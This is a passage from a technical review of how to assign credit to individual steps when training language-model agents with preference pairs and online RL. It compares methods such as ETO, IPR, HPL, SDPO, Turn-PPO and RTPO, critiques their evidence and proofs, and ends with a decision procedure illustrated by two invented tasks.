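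The same agent finishes both branches, so neither has the advantage of being completed by an expert. The loss is plain DPO, with no SFT term. It can cover the first turn after the branching point, the first three turns or everything that follows, so the experiment can vary the length of the compared text without changing the labels. All the agents below started from the same Qwen3-8B model, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

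| Training pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Whole episodes | 75.0% |
| Branches at uncertain points | 70.3% |
| Branches at skill calls | 80.5% |
| Whole episodes and uncertain points, loss on 1 turn | 79.7% |
| Whole episodes and uncertain points, loss on 3 turns | 82.8% |
| Whole episodes and uncertain points, loss on all later turns | 82.0% |

Training on pairs of whole episodes together with pairs branched at uncertain points improved the agent, though neither kind did on its own. The mixture helped even when the loss covered a single turn. This suggests that a mixture can work without suffix pairs or an SFT term if the labels are fair.

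The evidence is modest, though. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of successes in 128 episodes, so the standard error is about 3.5 points. The agent trained with the best mixture completed nine more tasks than the starting agent, and the results for three turns and all later turns differ by one task.

An agent trained only on branches at skill calls succeeded nearly as often, but it called 4.3 skills per episode and only 42% of the calls worked. With the three-turn mixture, it made 0.7 calls per episode and 94% of them worked. The trajectory pairs may have discouraged useless calls, since they compare complete episodes, but this isn't certain because the branching points also differed.

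### Cutting runs into groups of actions

Some mistakes take several actions to make or avoid. To fetch an apple from the fridge, an agent has to walk to the fridge, open it and take the apple, and none of these actions is worth much without the others. In Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Gao and colleagues therefore add a middle level whose unit is a group of consecutive actions.

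They tried four ways to cut an expert's run into groups:

- **Fixed number:** three groups of equal length.
- **Fixed size:** three steps in each group.
- **Uncertainty:** a cut wherever the SFT agent is unusually unsure what to do next. The threshold marks the most uncertain 20% of actions in the training data.
- **Semantic:** GPT-4o reads the run and divides it into sub-tasks, such as finding an object or operating an appliance.

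For each group of expert actions, the SFT agent starts from the same history and produces a group with the same number of actions. The expert's group is the preferred one in the pair. HPL scores each group the same way IPR scores an action, with five rollouts by the SFT agent.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an ALFWorld task, "put a clean apple in fridge", using three rollouts instead of five. The agent is holding a dirty apple, and the group consists of two actions, going to the sink and washing the apple. In two rollouts the agent then opens the fridge and puts the apple inside. In the other, it tries to put the apple in without opening the fridge and never completes the task. The group's score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

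The washing was fine, and the rollout failed for an unrelated reason. An average of three such rollouts has a standard error of about 0.27.

The full loss is IPR's combined loss plus a DPO term for groups:

loss = SFT loss + trajectory loss + suffix loss + group loss

HPL doesn't train on all the groups from the start. It sorts them by length and by reward gap, which is the expert group's score minus the agent group's score. Three bands for each produce a grid of nine boxes. On ALFWorld, the length bands are roughly up to three steps, four to six, and more than six. The gap bands are roughly above 0.7, from 0.4 to 0.7, and below 0.4. Training has three phases:

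1. Only short groups with a large gap.
2. The same groups, plus short groups with a medium gap and medium-length groups with a large gap.
3. All nine boxes.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a curriculum that moves from easy skills to hard ones. Xiong and colleagues had proposed something similar in their IPR paper, with severe errors corrected before slight ones.

The order also puts the most reliable labels first. With five rollouts and a reward of 0 or 1, a gap above 0.7 must be at least 0.8. If two groups are equally good and each leads to success half the time, the expert's group gets a lead that large about 1% of the time and a lead of any size 38% of the time. The first phase therefore contains few pairs whose gap is due only to chance, and the third contains many.

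Scoring groups takes fewer model calls than scoring every step because there are fewer groups than steps. On ALFWorld, the group-level part took 194,000 to 221,000 calls, compared with about 750,000 for IPR's step-level part. But HPL also trains on IPR's suffix pairs. If it scores them the same way IPR does, the complete method takes more calls than IPR.

### What groups and the curriculum add

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three seeds. The overall averages also include the success rates on WebShop and InterCode-SQL. The last column gives the overall average for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

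| Way of cutting | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | WebShop reward | InterCode-SQL reward | Average, 7B | Average, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 78.33 | 78.86 | 62.11 | 69.55 | 65.20 | 58.45 |
| Fixed size | 85.71 | 78.61 | 62.01 | 69.40 | 66.29 | 56.74 |
| Uncertainty | 83.10 | 83.33 | 62.79 | 69.21 | 66.93 | 56.95 |
| Semantic | 82.62 | 84.08 | 62.97 | 70.37 | 67.28 | 59.44 |

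Every version beat ETO and IPR, which averaged 63.5 and 63.8 with the 7B model. About three quarters of the semantic version's lead over IPR comes from the two ALFWorld columns. On WebShop and InterCode-SQL, the lead is 1.0 to 1.5 points.

An ALFWorld example shows the kind of error that comparing groups of actions might correct. The agent has to put a cool mug in a cabinet. After IPR training, it finds a mug, puts it straight into a cabinet, decides that the task is complete and wastes its remaining turns. After HPL training, it cools the mug in the fridge first. On the new tasks, the semantic version of HPL completed 14 of 18 that involve examining an object and 13 of 17 that involve moving two objects, while IPR completed 11 of each.

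The best way to cut is less clear. Semantic cutting had the highest average for both models, but its lead over uncertainty-based cutting was only 0.35 points for the 7B model, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5.

The two fixed methods give a better idea of how noisy the comparison is. If an ALFWorld run has about ten steps, dividing it into three equal groups is almost the same as dividing it into groups of three steps. Yet fixed size scored 7 points higher on familiar tasks with the 7B model, and fixed number scored 8 points higher on new tasks with the 1.5B model. These differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. But the seeds may all have used the same set of pairs, in which case the standard deviations leave out the variation from building those pairs. The curriculum also differs between the two methods, since groups of exactly three steps nearly all fall into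 one length band.

Gao and colleagues also removed the DPO losses one at a time from the 7B version. Removing the group loss hurt performance most on every benchmark. The remaining loss is essentially IPR's, so this result largely repeats HPL's lead over IPR. Removing one loss at a time also doesn't show how well groups would work without the other two levels.

A separate experiment tested the curriculum. The figures are overall averages, apparently from one run each.

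| Order of the group pairs | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 57.58 | 65.30 |
| By length only | 57.52 | 66.74 |
| By reward gap only | 58.25 | 66.94 |
| By both | 58.73 | 67.81 |

For the 7B model, adding groups in no particular order raised the average from IPR's 63.8 to 65.3, and the curriculum raised it by another 2.5 points, so the order mattered more than the groups themselves. For the 1.5B model, the groups added 2.1 points and the curriculum 1.2. Sorting by reward gap did slightly better than sorting by length for both models. One would expect this if part of the benefit comes from using reliable labels first, but the differences are too small to confirm this explanation.

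### The bias-variance proposition

Gao and colleagues also support HPL with a mathematical proposition that, for a suitable group length, group pairs have almost as little bias as trajectory or suffix pairs and much less variance than either. Bias here is the systematic error in the training loss, and variance is how much the loss changes from one collection of runs to another. The pairs called "step-level" in the proposition are suffix pairs, so it does not cover pairs of single actions.

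Let N be the number of runs, T the number of steps in each and k the number of steps in a group. According to the proposition, the variance for groups is at most about k/T times the variance for either of the other levels, apart from a constant. The appendix derives these sizes:

| Level | Pairs | Order of the variance | With N = 1,000, T = 12, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | N | 1/N | 1/1,000 |
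| Suffix | N·T | 1/(N·T) | 1/12,000 |
| Group | N·T/k | k/(N·T) | 1/4,000 |

The claim holds for trajectory pairs, since 1/4,000 is a quarter of 1/1,000 and k/T is also a quarter. It doesn't follow for suffix pairs. By the appendix's formulas, the variance for groups is k times as large as for suffixes, or three times in this example. For the claim to be true, the variance for groups would have to be about 1/48,000. The only argument in the proof is that "an identical comparision" gives the result, but that comparison gives a different one.

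The claim could still be true in an extreme case. Suffixes from one run overlap, so twelve of them carry less information than twelve independent pairs. If they were so similar that twelve carried no more information than one, their variance would be of order 1/N, and groups would have the advantage that Gao and colleagues describe. The proof would need to show that the overlap is this severe, but it only gives an upper limit on the overlap's effect, which can't establish that suffixes are worse.

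The proof also treats groups from the same run as independent because they don't overlap. But they share a task, and on a hard task the agent is likely to do badly in all of them. This would make the variance for groups higher than the figure in the table.

*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* reports a less surprising result for an online method. In its analysis, the bias and variance of the combined estimate both lie between those of a step-level estimate and those of an ideal estimate.

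The limit on bias has another problem. It is

bias ≤ 2β · R · γ^k / (1 − γ)

where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Gao and colleagues say that γ is close to 1 on their benchmarks, which makes the denominator tiny. With R = 1 and their β of 0.3, the formula gives these values:

| γ | Limit on bias for three-step groups | Group length needed for a limit of 0.1 |
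|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 58 | 637 |

The DPO loss on a pair is 0.69 when training begins, so a limit of 58 on its error is too loose to be informative. An episode that ends after 30 turns also cannot contain a group of 637 steps. Gao and colleagues mention rescaling the rewards, which would lower the limit but would shrink the real differences between runs by the same factor.

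The difficulty arises because these environments give a reward only at the end. A group that finishes before the end contains no reward, so two such groups differ in value only through what happens afterwards. The proof starts from a definition that includes this later value, but then leaves it out when calculating a group's value and counts it as error. HPL's rollouts do estimate the later value, so the proof describes a different quantity from the one the method uses.

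The limits do not account for errors in the labels. They would be the same with one rollout per group or a thousand, even though Gao and colleagues introduce groups partly because estimates from a few rollouts are noisy.

HPL scored higher than IPR on all three benchmarks, and those results hold whether or not the proposition is right. But the proposition gives no reason to expect the same gain elsewhere.

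Groups could also help for a simpler reason, which is that a group of steps is more likely than a single step to contain a real mistake. If an agent makes a mistake at 5% of steps, a group of three contains at least one 14% of the time. Suppose, as in the earlier example with invented success rates, that five rollouts put the expert ahead in 86% of pairs with a real mistake and 38% of pairs without one. If a developer keeps every pair in which the expert is ahead, 89% of the single-step pairs contain no real mistake, compared with 73% of the group pairs.

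In this calculation, the labels improve only because a group is more likely than a single action to contain a mistake. The rollouts are no more accurate. However, a group with one mistake usually also contains two sound actions, and training makes those less likely too.

### How many turns to compare

If groups involve this trade-off, those of medium length should work best. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SDPO* with conversations from the SOTOPIA benchmark, which gives each of two characters a private goal, for example in a negotiation. GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieved its goal from 0 to 10.

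The method starts with a conversation in which the agent scored below 7. GPT-4o picks the turn where the agent most needed to do better, and the agent continues the conversation five times from just before that turn. If the best new conversation scores higher than the original, the two form a pair. GPT-4o then selects the part of the better conversation that led to the higher score, and the loss compares it with a part of the same length from the worse one.

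Ma and colleagues varied the length of this segment, always starting from the same turn. All the agents use Llama-3.1-8B.

| Text in the loss | Goal score against a copy of itself | Goal score against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT agent) | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| 1 turn | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 turns | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 turns | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Length chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| Everything to the end | 8.19 | 7.97 |

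This is the best-controlled comparison of lengths so far, because the conversations and their ranking stay the same. Three to five turns did better than one turn or the whole remainder against both opponents. Letting GPT-4o choose the length looks even better, but it chose three turns in 89% of pairs, so most of the training data was the same as in the three-turn version. Each score comes from a single test, and the extra 0.16 points may be noise.

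Single-turn pairs improved the agent here, apparently with the same learning rate and β that made training on ETO's step pairs collapse. There were only 1,019 pairs, and the agent wrote both sides of each. In another test, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred conversations. They scored higher than the agent's own, but the agent trained on them did worse, scoring 8.11 instead of 8.42 when paired with a copy of itself. Ma and colleagues noticed that the agent gave the GPT-4-turbo text a much lower probability than the rejected text. This supports the suspicion that differences in style between expert and agent contributed to ETO's collapse.

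Training also collapsed when the rejected segment was longer than the preferred one. With three rejected turns against one preferred turn, or five against three, the agent could no longer hold a conversation. When the rejected segment was shorter, the agent scored 7.77 (one rejected turn against three preferred) and 8.07 (three against five).

Ma and colleagues explain this with the normalising constant Z, which in their derivation cancels only if both segments have the same number of turns. But Rafailov and colleagues' result implies that unequal lengths are not a problem in themselves, at least in a deterministic environment. An uncancelled constant also doesn't easily explain why training collapsed only when the rejected side was longer. Likelihood displacement fits the pattern better, since Razin and colleagues' similarity score tends to be higher when the rejected text is the longer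 one. Whichever explanation is right, matching the lengths is a simple precaution, and HPL also does this.

Some faults can't be seen in a single turn. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a role-playing agent that ends every reply to a distressed user with a question. Each question seems caring, but twenty in a row are mechanical. When a language model judged five agents one turn at a time, its ranking for interactive ability agreed with human raters on only 20% of comparisons. Judging whole sessions raised agreement to 83%.

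Zhang and colleagues trained one 32-billion-parameter model on single-turn pairs and another on ten-turn segments that continued the same conversation. Human raters gave the starting model 3.32, the single-turn version 3.22 and the segment version 3.37. The gain from segments is tiny, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing more text because the labels changed too. The results suggest that turn-level training can make an agent slightly worse when the labels don't reflect what people care about.

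A segment can be made up of turns that aren't adjacent. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) pair a web agent's failed run with a successful run by GPT-4o, then keep only a few turns from each. They keep the turns in GPT-4o's run to which the agent assigns the lowest probability, since it has most to learn from them, and the turns in the failed run to which it assigns the highest, since it is most likely to repeat them.

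On 125 simple web tasks, with the same rule for when to ask GPT-4o for help, trimming raised the number of successes from 38.0 to 40.5 with DPO. It lowered the number from 42.0 to 40.5 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. Trimming cut the training computation by 41% with DPO and by 33% with SimPO.

The rule for failed runs is the opposite of tlm-DRE's, where Zhao and colleagues give confident steps less weight because they are usually correct. Trimming a failed run to the agent's most probable turns concentrates the penalty on turns that probably include many routine ones, such as opening the right page.

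## Choosing the level for a given task

Finer comparisons take more work to build, so a developer needs a reason to expect a gain from them. The most direct evidence comes from comparing ETO, which trains on pairs of whole trajectories, with IPR, which adds suffix pairs chosen by rollouts. Two research groups have published this comparison, with very different results. The benefit probably depends on the task, particularly on how many of its turns affect the outcome.

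### ETO and IPR in two papers

The table shows average scores across the benchmarks in each paper.

| Comparison | Base model | ETO | IPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 3.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.47 ± 0.47 | 63.82 ± 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.43 ± 0.86 | 55.49 ± 0.78 | 0.06 |

Gao and colleagues average six measures and Xiong and colleagues average four, but this explains little of the difference. On the four measures the papers share, the gaps in the rerun are 0.36 and 0.25.

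Gao and colleagues trained each agent with three random seeds. The standard error of the 7B gap is therefore about 0.5, and a rough 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 1.7, which excludes a three-point lead. With the smaller model, IPR was ahead on only two of the six measures.

The evidence for the three-point lead also has weaknesses. Xiong and colleagues report each method's best score from any round, without the spread between runs. Their ETO scores for WebShop and ALFWorld match those of Song and colleagues to the decimal, so they probably come from the earlier paper. If so, the two methods started from different SFT agents on WebShop, trained on 1,938 tasks for ETO and 1,624 for IPR. But ETO had the better starting agent, so this mismatch can't explain why IPR scored higher.

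Xiong and colleagues also found that IPR led ETO by almost six points on WebShop with Llama-3-8B, a model that Song and colleagues did not test. They presumably ran ETO themselves for that model, so copied baselines do not fully explain IPR's lead. The number of rounds may matter too, since IPR reached its best WebShop score in the fourth round, while Gao and colleagues describe a protocol in which the agent explores only once. They also used different base models and a different expert, GPT-4o. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

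Step-level pairs don't always outperform trajectory-level pairs. In the rerun on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, step-level IPR only matched trajectory-level ETO, despite making far more model calls. IPR also isn't a pure test of step-level pairs, because its loss includes other terms.

### Decision density

Pernot and Retault propose a property of the task that should predict when finer credit helps. The decision density is the share of turns that are critical, meaning that the agent's choice affects the final reward, unlike at a routine turn:

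ρ = average number of critical turns per run / number of turns per run

This ρ is unrelated to the log-ratio ρ(t) in the DPO formulas. Density depends on the agent as well as the task, because a turn with one disastrous option is routine for an agent that never takes that option.

The theory concerns policy-gradient methods, which are online algorithms such as PPO and GRPO. A trajectory-level method gives each run a single number, the advantage, which measures how far the run's reward is above or below the average. It then multiplies the gradient of every action's log-probability by the advantage.

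At a routine turn, such as a coding agent's choice between two test commands, the average advantage c is the same after every action. The average push on the agent's weights is then

c · Σ π(a) · ∇ log π(a) = c · ∇ Σ π(a) = c · ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. The push is zero only on average, however. In a successful run, the update favours whichever test command the agent happened to choose, and in a failed run it does the opposite. Routine turns therefore add variance but no signal. A turn-level method with a perfect estimate of each action's value gives both commands an advantage of exactly zero, so it adds no noise there.

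Pernot and Retault measure the effect with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average gradient divided by its standard deviation. Suppose the number of critical turns stays fixed while a task gains routine ones. The variance of the trajectory-level gradient grows in proportion to the length of the run, while the turn-level variance stays roughly constant. Since standard deviation is the square root of variance,

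turn-level ratio / trajectory-level ratio = constant × ρ^(−1/2)

If two turns in a 50-turn run matter, ρ is 0.04 and ρ^(−1/2) is 5. The law leaves the constant unspecified, so the 5 means only that turn-level credit has five times the advantage it would have in an otherwise similar task where every turn matters.

A run's length matters only through its number of routine turns. A 100-turn task with 80 critical turns has a factor of 1.1, while a 20-turn task with one critical turn has a factor of 4.5.

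#### The controlled test

To test the law, Pernot and Retault built an artificial environment called Diluted Doors. A small transformer agent has to pick the one correct door at each critical turn. Between critical turns, it passes through a fixed number of routine turns, where every path leads to an equivalent continuation. With 50 routine turns for each critical one, the density of critical turns is exactly 1/51.

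At that density, turn-level credit had 17.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio of trajectory-level credit. When every turn was critical, it still had 2.3 times the ratio, so the constant in this environment is about 2.3. The fitted exponent was −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5.

At a density of 1/51, the turn-level signal was 17 times as clear, but the trajectory-level method needed only 2.1 times as many training steps to reach an average reward of 0.9. When every turn was critical, the two methods needed about the same number. These counts leave out the extra rollouts used to estimate values at every state the agent visited, so a turn-level method can need half as many updates and still play more episodes.

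#### When the step estimates are noisy

These results assume accurate estimates of each action's value. If the estimates contain random errors, the formula becomes

constant / √(ρ + e)

where e is the variance per turn that the errors add to the gradient. The table leaves out the constant.

| Error variance (e) | Factor at ρ = 0.04 | Factor at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.04 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
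| 0.12 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.46 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Step-level credit can help most on tasks with few critical turns, but those tasks also suffer most when the estimates are poor. The formula covers only errors that average to zero. Pernot and Retault warn that systematic errors can point the update in the wrong direction, and ETO's one-sided step labels had errors of that kind.

#### What carries over to DPO pairs

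The law applies to DPO only by analogy, partly because the proof assumes a single policy, while the pairs combine expert and agent text. DPO also makes several passes over a fixed set of pairs, so the noise from a routine turn may never average out. Its update also depends on the margin, which the theory does not include.

The basic mechanism should still apply, because the more routine turns a pair of whole trajectories contains, the more of the update is noise.

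Low density also makes step-level pairs harder to label, since most comparisons are between equally good actions. Suppose an agent makes two real mistakes in 100 turns. If 5% of equal comparisons and 38% of real mistakes pass the filter, as in the earlier example with five rollouts, nearly 90% of the resulting pairs will rank one action above another that is equally good. A developer with a low-density task needs a way to find the critical turns before comparing actions at them.

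Zhang's CARL, an online method that updates only the actions where the agent was uncertain, matched ordinary training with 72% fewer gradient updates. This hints that important actions can be sparse in real agent tasks. Uncertainty is an imperfect guide to importance, though, because an agent can hesitate between two equally good commands.

### The same choice in online training

Developers who train agents online also have to decide how finely to assign credit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, compared three answers. GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, based on how the run's reward compares with those of other attempts at the task. Token-level PPO trains a critic, a model that predicts the final reward, and calculates an advantage for each token. Turn-PPO treats the agent's whole response as one action. Leaving out discounting, its advantage in the simplest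 case is

advantage of a turn = predicted reward before the next turn − predicted reward before this one

For the last turn, the actual reward replaces the next prediction. The table gives average rewards, and "crash" means that training collapsed.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
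| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

On WebShop, GRPO did nearly as well as Turn-PPO when its training didn't collapse. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, GRPO failed completely. Li, Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent the collapses on WebShop by changing how GRPO normalises rewards, removing its penalty for drift and using more varied batches. The more varied batches delayed the collapse, but the other two changes made almost no difference.

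They partly blame the shared advantage and the high variance of estimates based on a few attempts. But the task can't be the only cause, because GRPO was stable on WebShop when the same Qwen3 model ran without long reasoning.

The results don't favour the finest level either, since Turn-PPO beat token-level PPO in all five rows of the table. Some of the leads are tiny, though, and the table gives no spread between runs. Turns also allow discounting, which gives less weight to distant rewards and can steady the estimates. A discount factor of 0.99 leaves 90% of a reward after ten turns, but practically nothing after 3,000 tokens.

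#### Working backwards from the last turn

Turn-PPO learns its step values from complete runs. Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization measures them by branching, much as IPR does. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, describe the procedure:

1. Let the agent complete one run, and save the state of the environment before every turn.
2. Return to the last turn and sample several alternative responses. Give each one an advantage equal to its final reward minus the group's average, and update the agent on that turn's text.
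3. Move back one turn. Sample alternatives there and let the updated agent finish each episode.
4. Repeat until the first turn.

All the alternatives in a group start from the same situation, so an easy or difficult history can't affect their ranking. Working backwards through the turns also means that an agent already trained on the later turns judges the earlier ones. IPR, by contrast, keeps using the original SFT agent to finish its rollouts.

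On eight benchmarks of maths and knowledge questions with tools, RTPO averaged 61.7, compared with 53.7 for GRPO and 57.7 for SeeUPO, which also updates turn by turn. RTPO's lead over GRPO is 8 points, or 15% of GRPO's score. The paper reports an improvement of 21.5% because it subtracts GRPO's percentage gain over the untrained model from RTPO's. More than a third of the 8-point lead comes from seven extra correct answers on a 30-question maths test.

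RTPO also makes a change unrelated to credit, which is to use the same context for acting and training. The baseline agents acted on shortened histories but trained on full ones. When Li, Cao and colleagues had the agents in every method act on the full history, SeeUPO's average on four maths benchmarks rose from 48.8 to 76.3, and RTPO's lead over it shrank from 4.7 points to 2.8. That experiment left out GRPO, so it doesn't show how much turn-level credit adds to trajectory-level credit. The result does suggest that a developer should check what the agent sees in training and in use before collecting finer labels.

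#### Higher rewards from worse steps

An agent can also earn a higher trajectory reward while its individual steps get worse. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on DeepCoder-MT, a coding task in which the agent can revise its program over several turns. The trajectory reward rose by 0.331 during training, but the average step reward, the share of unit tests that each step's code passes, fell by 0.097.

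The trained model and the original one then each generated 16 actions from the same histories. The trained model's actions were better at only 46.8% of the coding states. In FrozenLake, a grid game where exact action values are available, they were better at 42.8%. After a deliberately inserted mistake, the trained model did better in about two thirds of cases in both tasks, so it had mainly learned to recover from errors.

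Part of the fall in step reward may reflect a change of strategy. An agent that plans to revise its code may sensibly submit it early, because a failed test can reveal the bug. But revising uses up turns. With a quarter of the usual turn limit, the trained model solved 29.2% of the coding tasks within eight attempts, while the original model solved 34.0%. With the full limit, the trained model solved 59.0% and the original 48.3%.

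Accurate step signals helped in FrozenLake, especially under tight limits. On BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark where no exact values exist, methods with finer credit did about as well as GRPO. This fits Pernot and Retault's condition that the estimates must be accurate.

Zhu and colleagues also kept step quality from falling without using step labels. Their BudgetMix method trains on whole-run rewards but varies the turn limit, so the agent sometimes has too few turns to repair its mistakes. Under the tightest limit, this raised GRPO's coding score from 29.2% to 38.1%.

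These experiments used online training, but trajectory-level pairs also reward a run for its outcome, no matter how many mistakes the agent had to fix along the way. Developers should therefore measure step quality separately if the agent has few turns or can't undo its actions.

### A decision procedure

A sensible default is to train on trajectory-level pairs with an SFT term, then add finer-grained pairs if the answers to five questions support them. The numbers below are rules of thumb.

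Replaying 50 stored histories twice each and comparing the observations tests whether the environment can return to the middle of an episode. Repeating identical branches, as Zhang recommends, helps show how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

If the environment can't be reset, stored text may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action and every recorded run succeeds. The logs would be identical whether the action raised the average chance of success by half or lowered it by half. A developer who can't reset the environment should normally stay with trajectory-level pairs, unless a reliable expert or a critic with a reference solution can supply the step labels.

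**What does a rollout cost?** Scoring the expert's and the agent's action at every step of a T-step run, with K rollouts each, takes about

K · T · (T − 1) turns

Scoring a 30-step run with five rollouts takes 4,350 turns. If that is too many, it is better to score fewer steps before reducing the number of rollouts.

One way to estimate label accuracy is to have someone judge 100 pairs by hand without knowing which action came from the expert, with "no difference" allowed as an answer. If 80 labels are right, the true accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%. Below about 70%, single-action pairs are unlikely to work well. It also helps to check whether the errors mostly favour the expert.

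Pernot and Retault suggest using rollouts from alternative actions to estimate how many turns matter. For example, one can pick 50 turns at random, sample two different actions at each, and finish the episode 20 times from each action. With a reward of 0 or 1, the average rewards of two equally good actions differ by 0.35 or more by chance up to 4% of the time, or in about two of the 50 comparisons. If ten turns show such a gap, subtracting the two expected by chance suggests that roughly a sixth of the turns matter. This is a low estimate, since the two sampled actions may be equally good even at a critical turn.

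If the expert rarely fails and a reader finds few mistakes in its runs, its choices can serve as labels, as in *Agentic-DPO*. If the expert fails often, its action should be labeled as better only when rollouts confirm that the action is better.

### Two invented tasks

Suppose one team is training an agent to repair web servers and another is training an agent to negotiate discounts with suppliers by email.

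| | Server repair | Supplier negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Can return to mid-episode | yes, from saved copies of the server | no |
| Turns per episode | 40 | 6 |
| Turns that matter | 3 (ρ = 0.075) | 4 (ρ = 0.67) |
| ρ^(−1/2) | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Turns to score one run, five rollouts per action | 7,800 | 150 |
| Expert's success rate | 95% | 60% |

The server team has good reason to try finer pairs, but it shouldn't score every turn. Suppose the agent makes one real mistake per run, which lowers its chance of success from 80% to 40%. The other 39 comparisons are between equally good actions, each with a 50% chance of success. With five rollouts per action and a threshold of 0.5 on the difference in success rate, each run produces on average about two false alarms and 0.4 correct detections, so about five in six of the resulting pairs rank one equally good action above another.

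A better plan is to have a language model pick six suspicious turns per run and to score only those, with 20 rollouts per action. If the team keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.35, about 2% of comparisons between equally good actions and 70% of the real mistakes pass. Assuming the six turns include the real mistake 80% of the time, each run yields an average of 0.10 false alarms and 0.56 real mistakes, so only 15% of the pairs are false alarms.

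If the nominated turns are spread evenly, this plan takes about 4,800 turns per run, fewer than scoring everything. For 1,000 runs, at three seconds per turn on 100 parallel servers, it takes 40 hours and produces about 660 pairs. Li, Zeng and colleagues had a similar number of pairs when step-level training worked for their web-research agent.

The team can then train one agent on trajectory-level pairs alone and another on the mixture, both with an SFT term. Detecting a three-point improvement at two standard errors takes about 2,200 test episodes per agent when success rates are near 50%. That is 88,000 turns per agent, a small addition to the 4.8 million turns used for labels.

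The negotiation team should use trajectory-level pairs. Most turns matter, so assigning credit to individual steps would help less, and scoring 1,000 runs would mean exchanging 150,000 emails with real suppliers. The human buyers who serve as experts also fail too often for the team to assume that each of their choices was right.

To build the pairs, the team can send the same order request to eight suppliers and compare the discounts. Some suppliers are more generous than others, so some labels will be wrong. Suppose rewards vary between suppliers with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the agent's negotiating was better by 0.1 in one of the two trajectories. If the variation follows a bell curve, the label is wrong 36% of the time. Comparing only suppliers with similar past discounts might halve the variation, which would cut the error rate to 24%. The team should also read a sample of the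 agent's emails after each round of training, because the average discount can rise while individual offers get worse, and a supplier may accept a bad offer before the agent can correct it.
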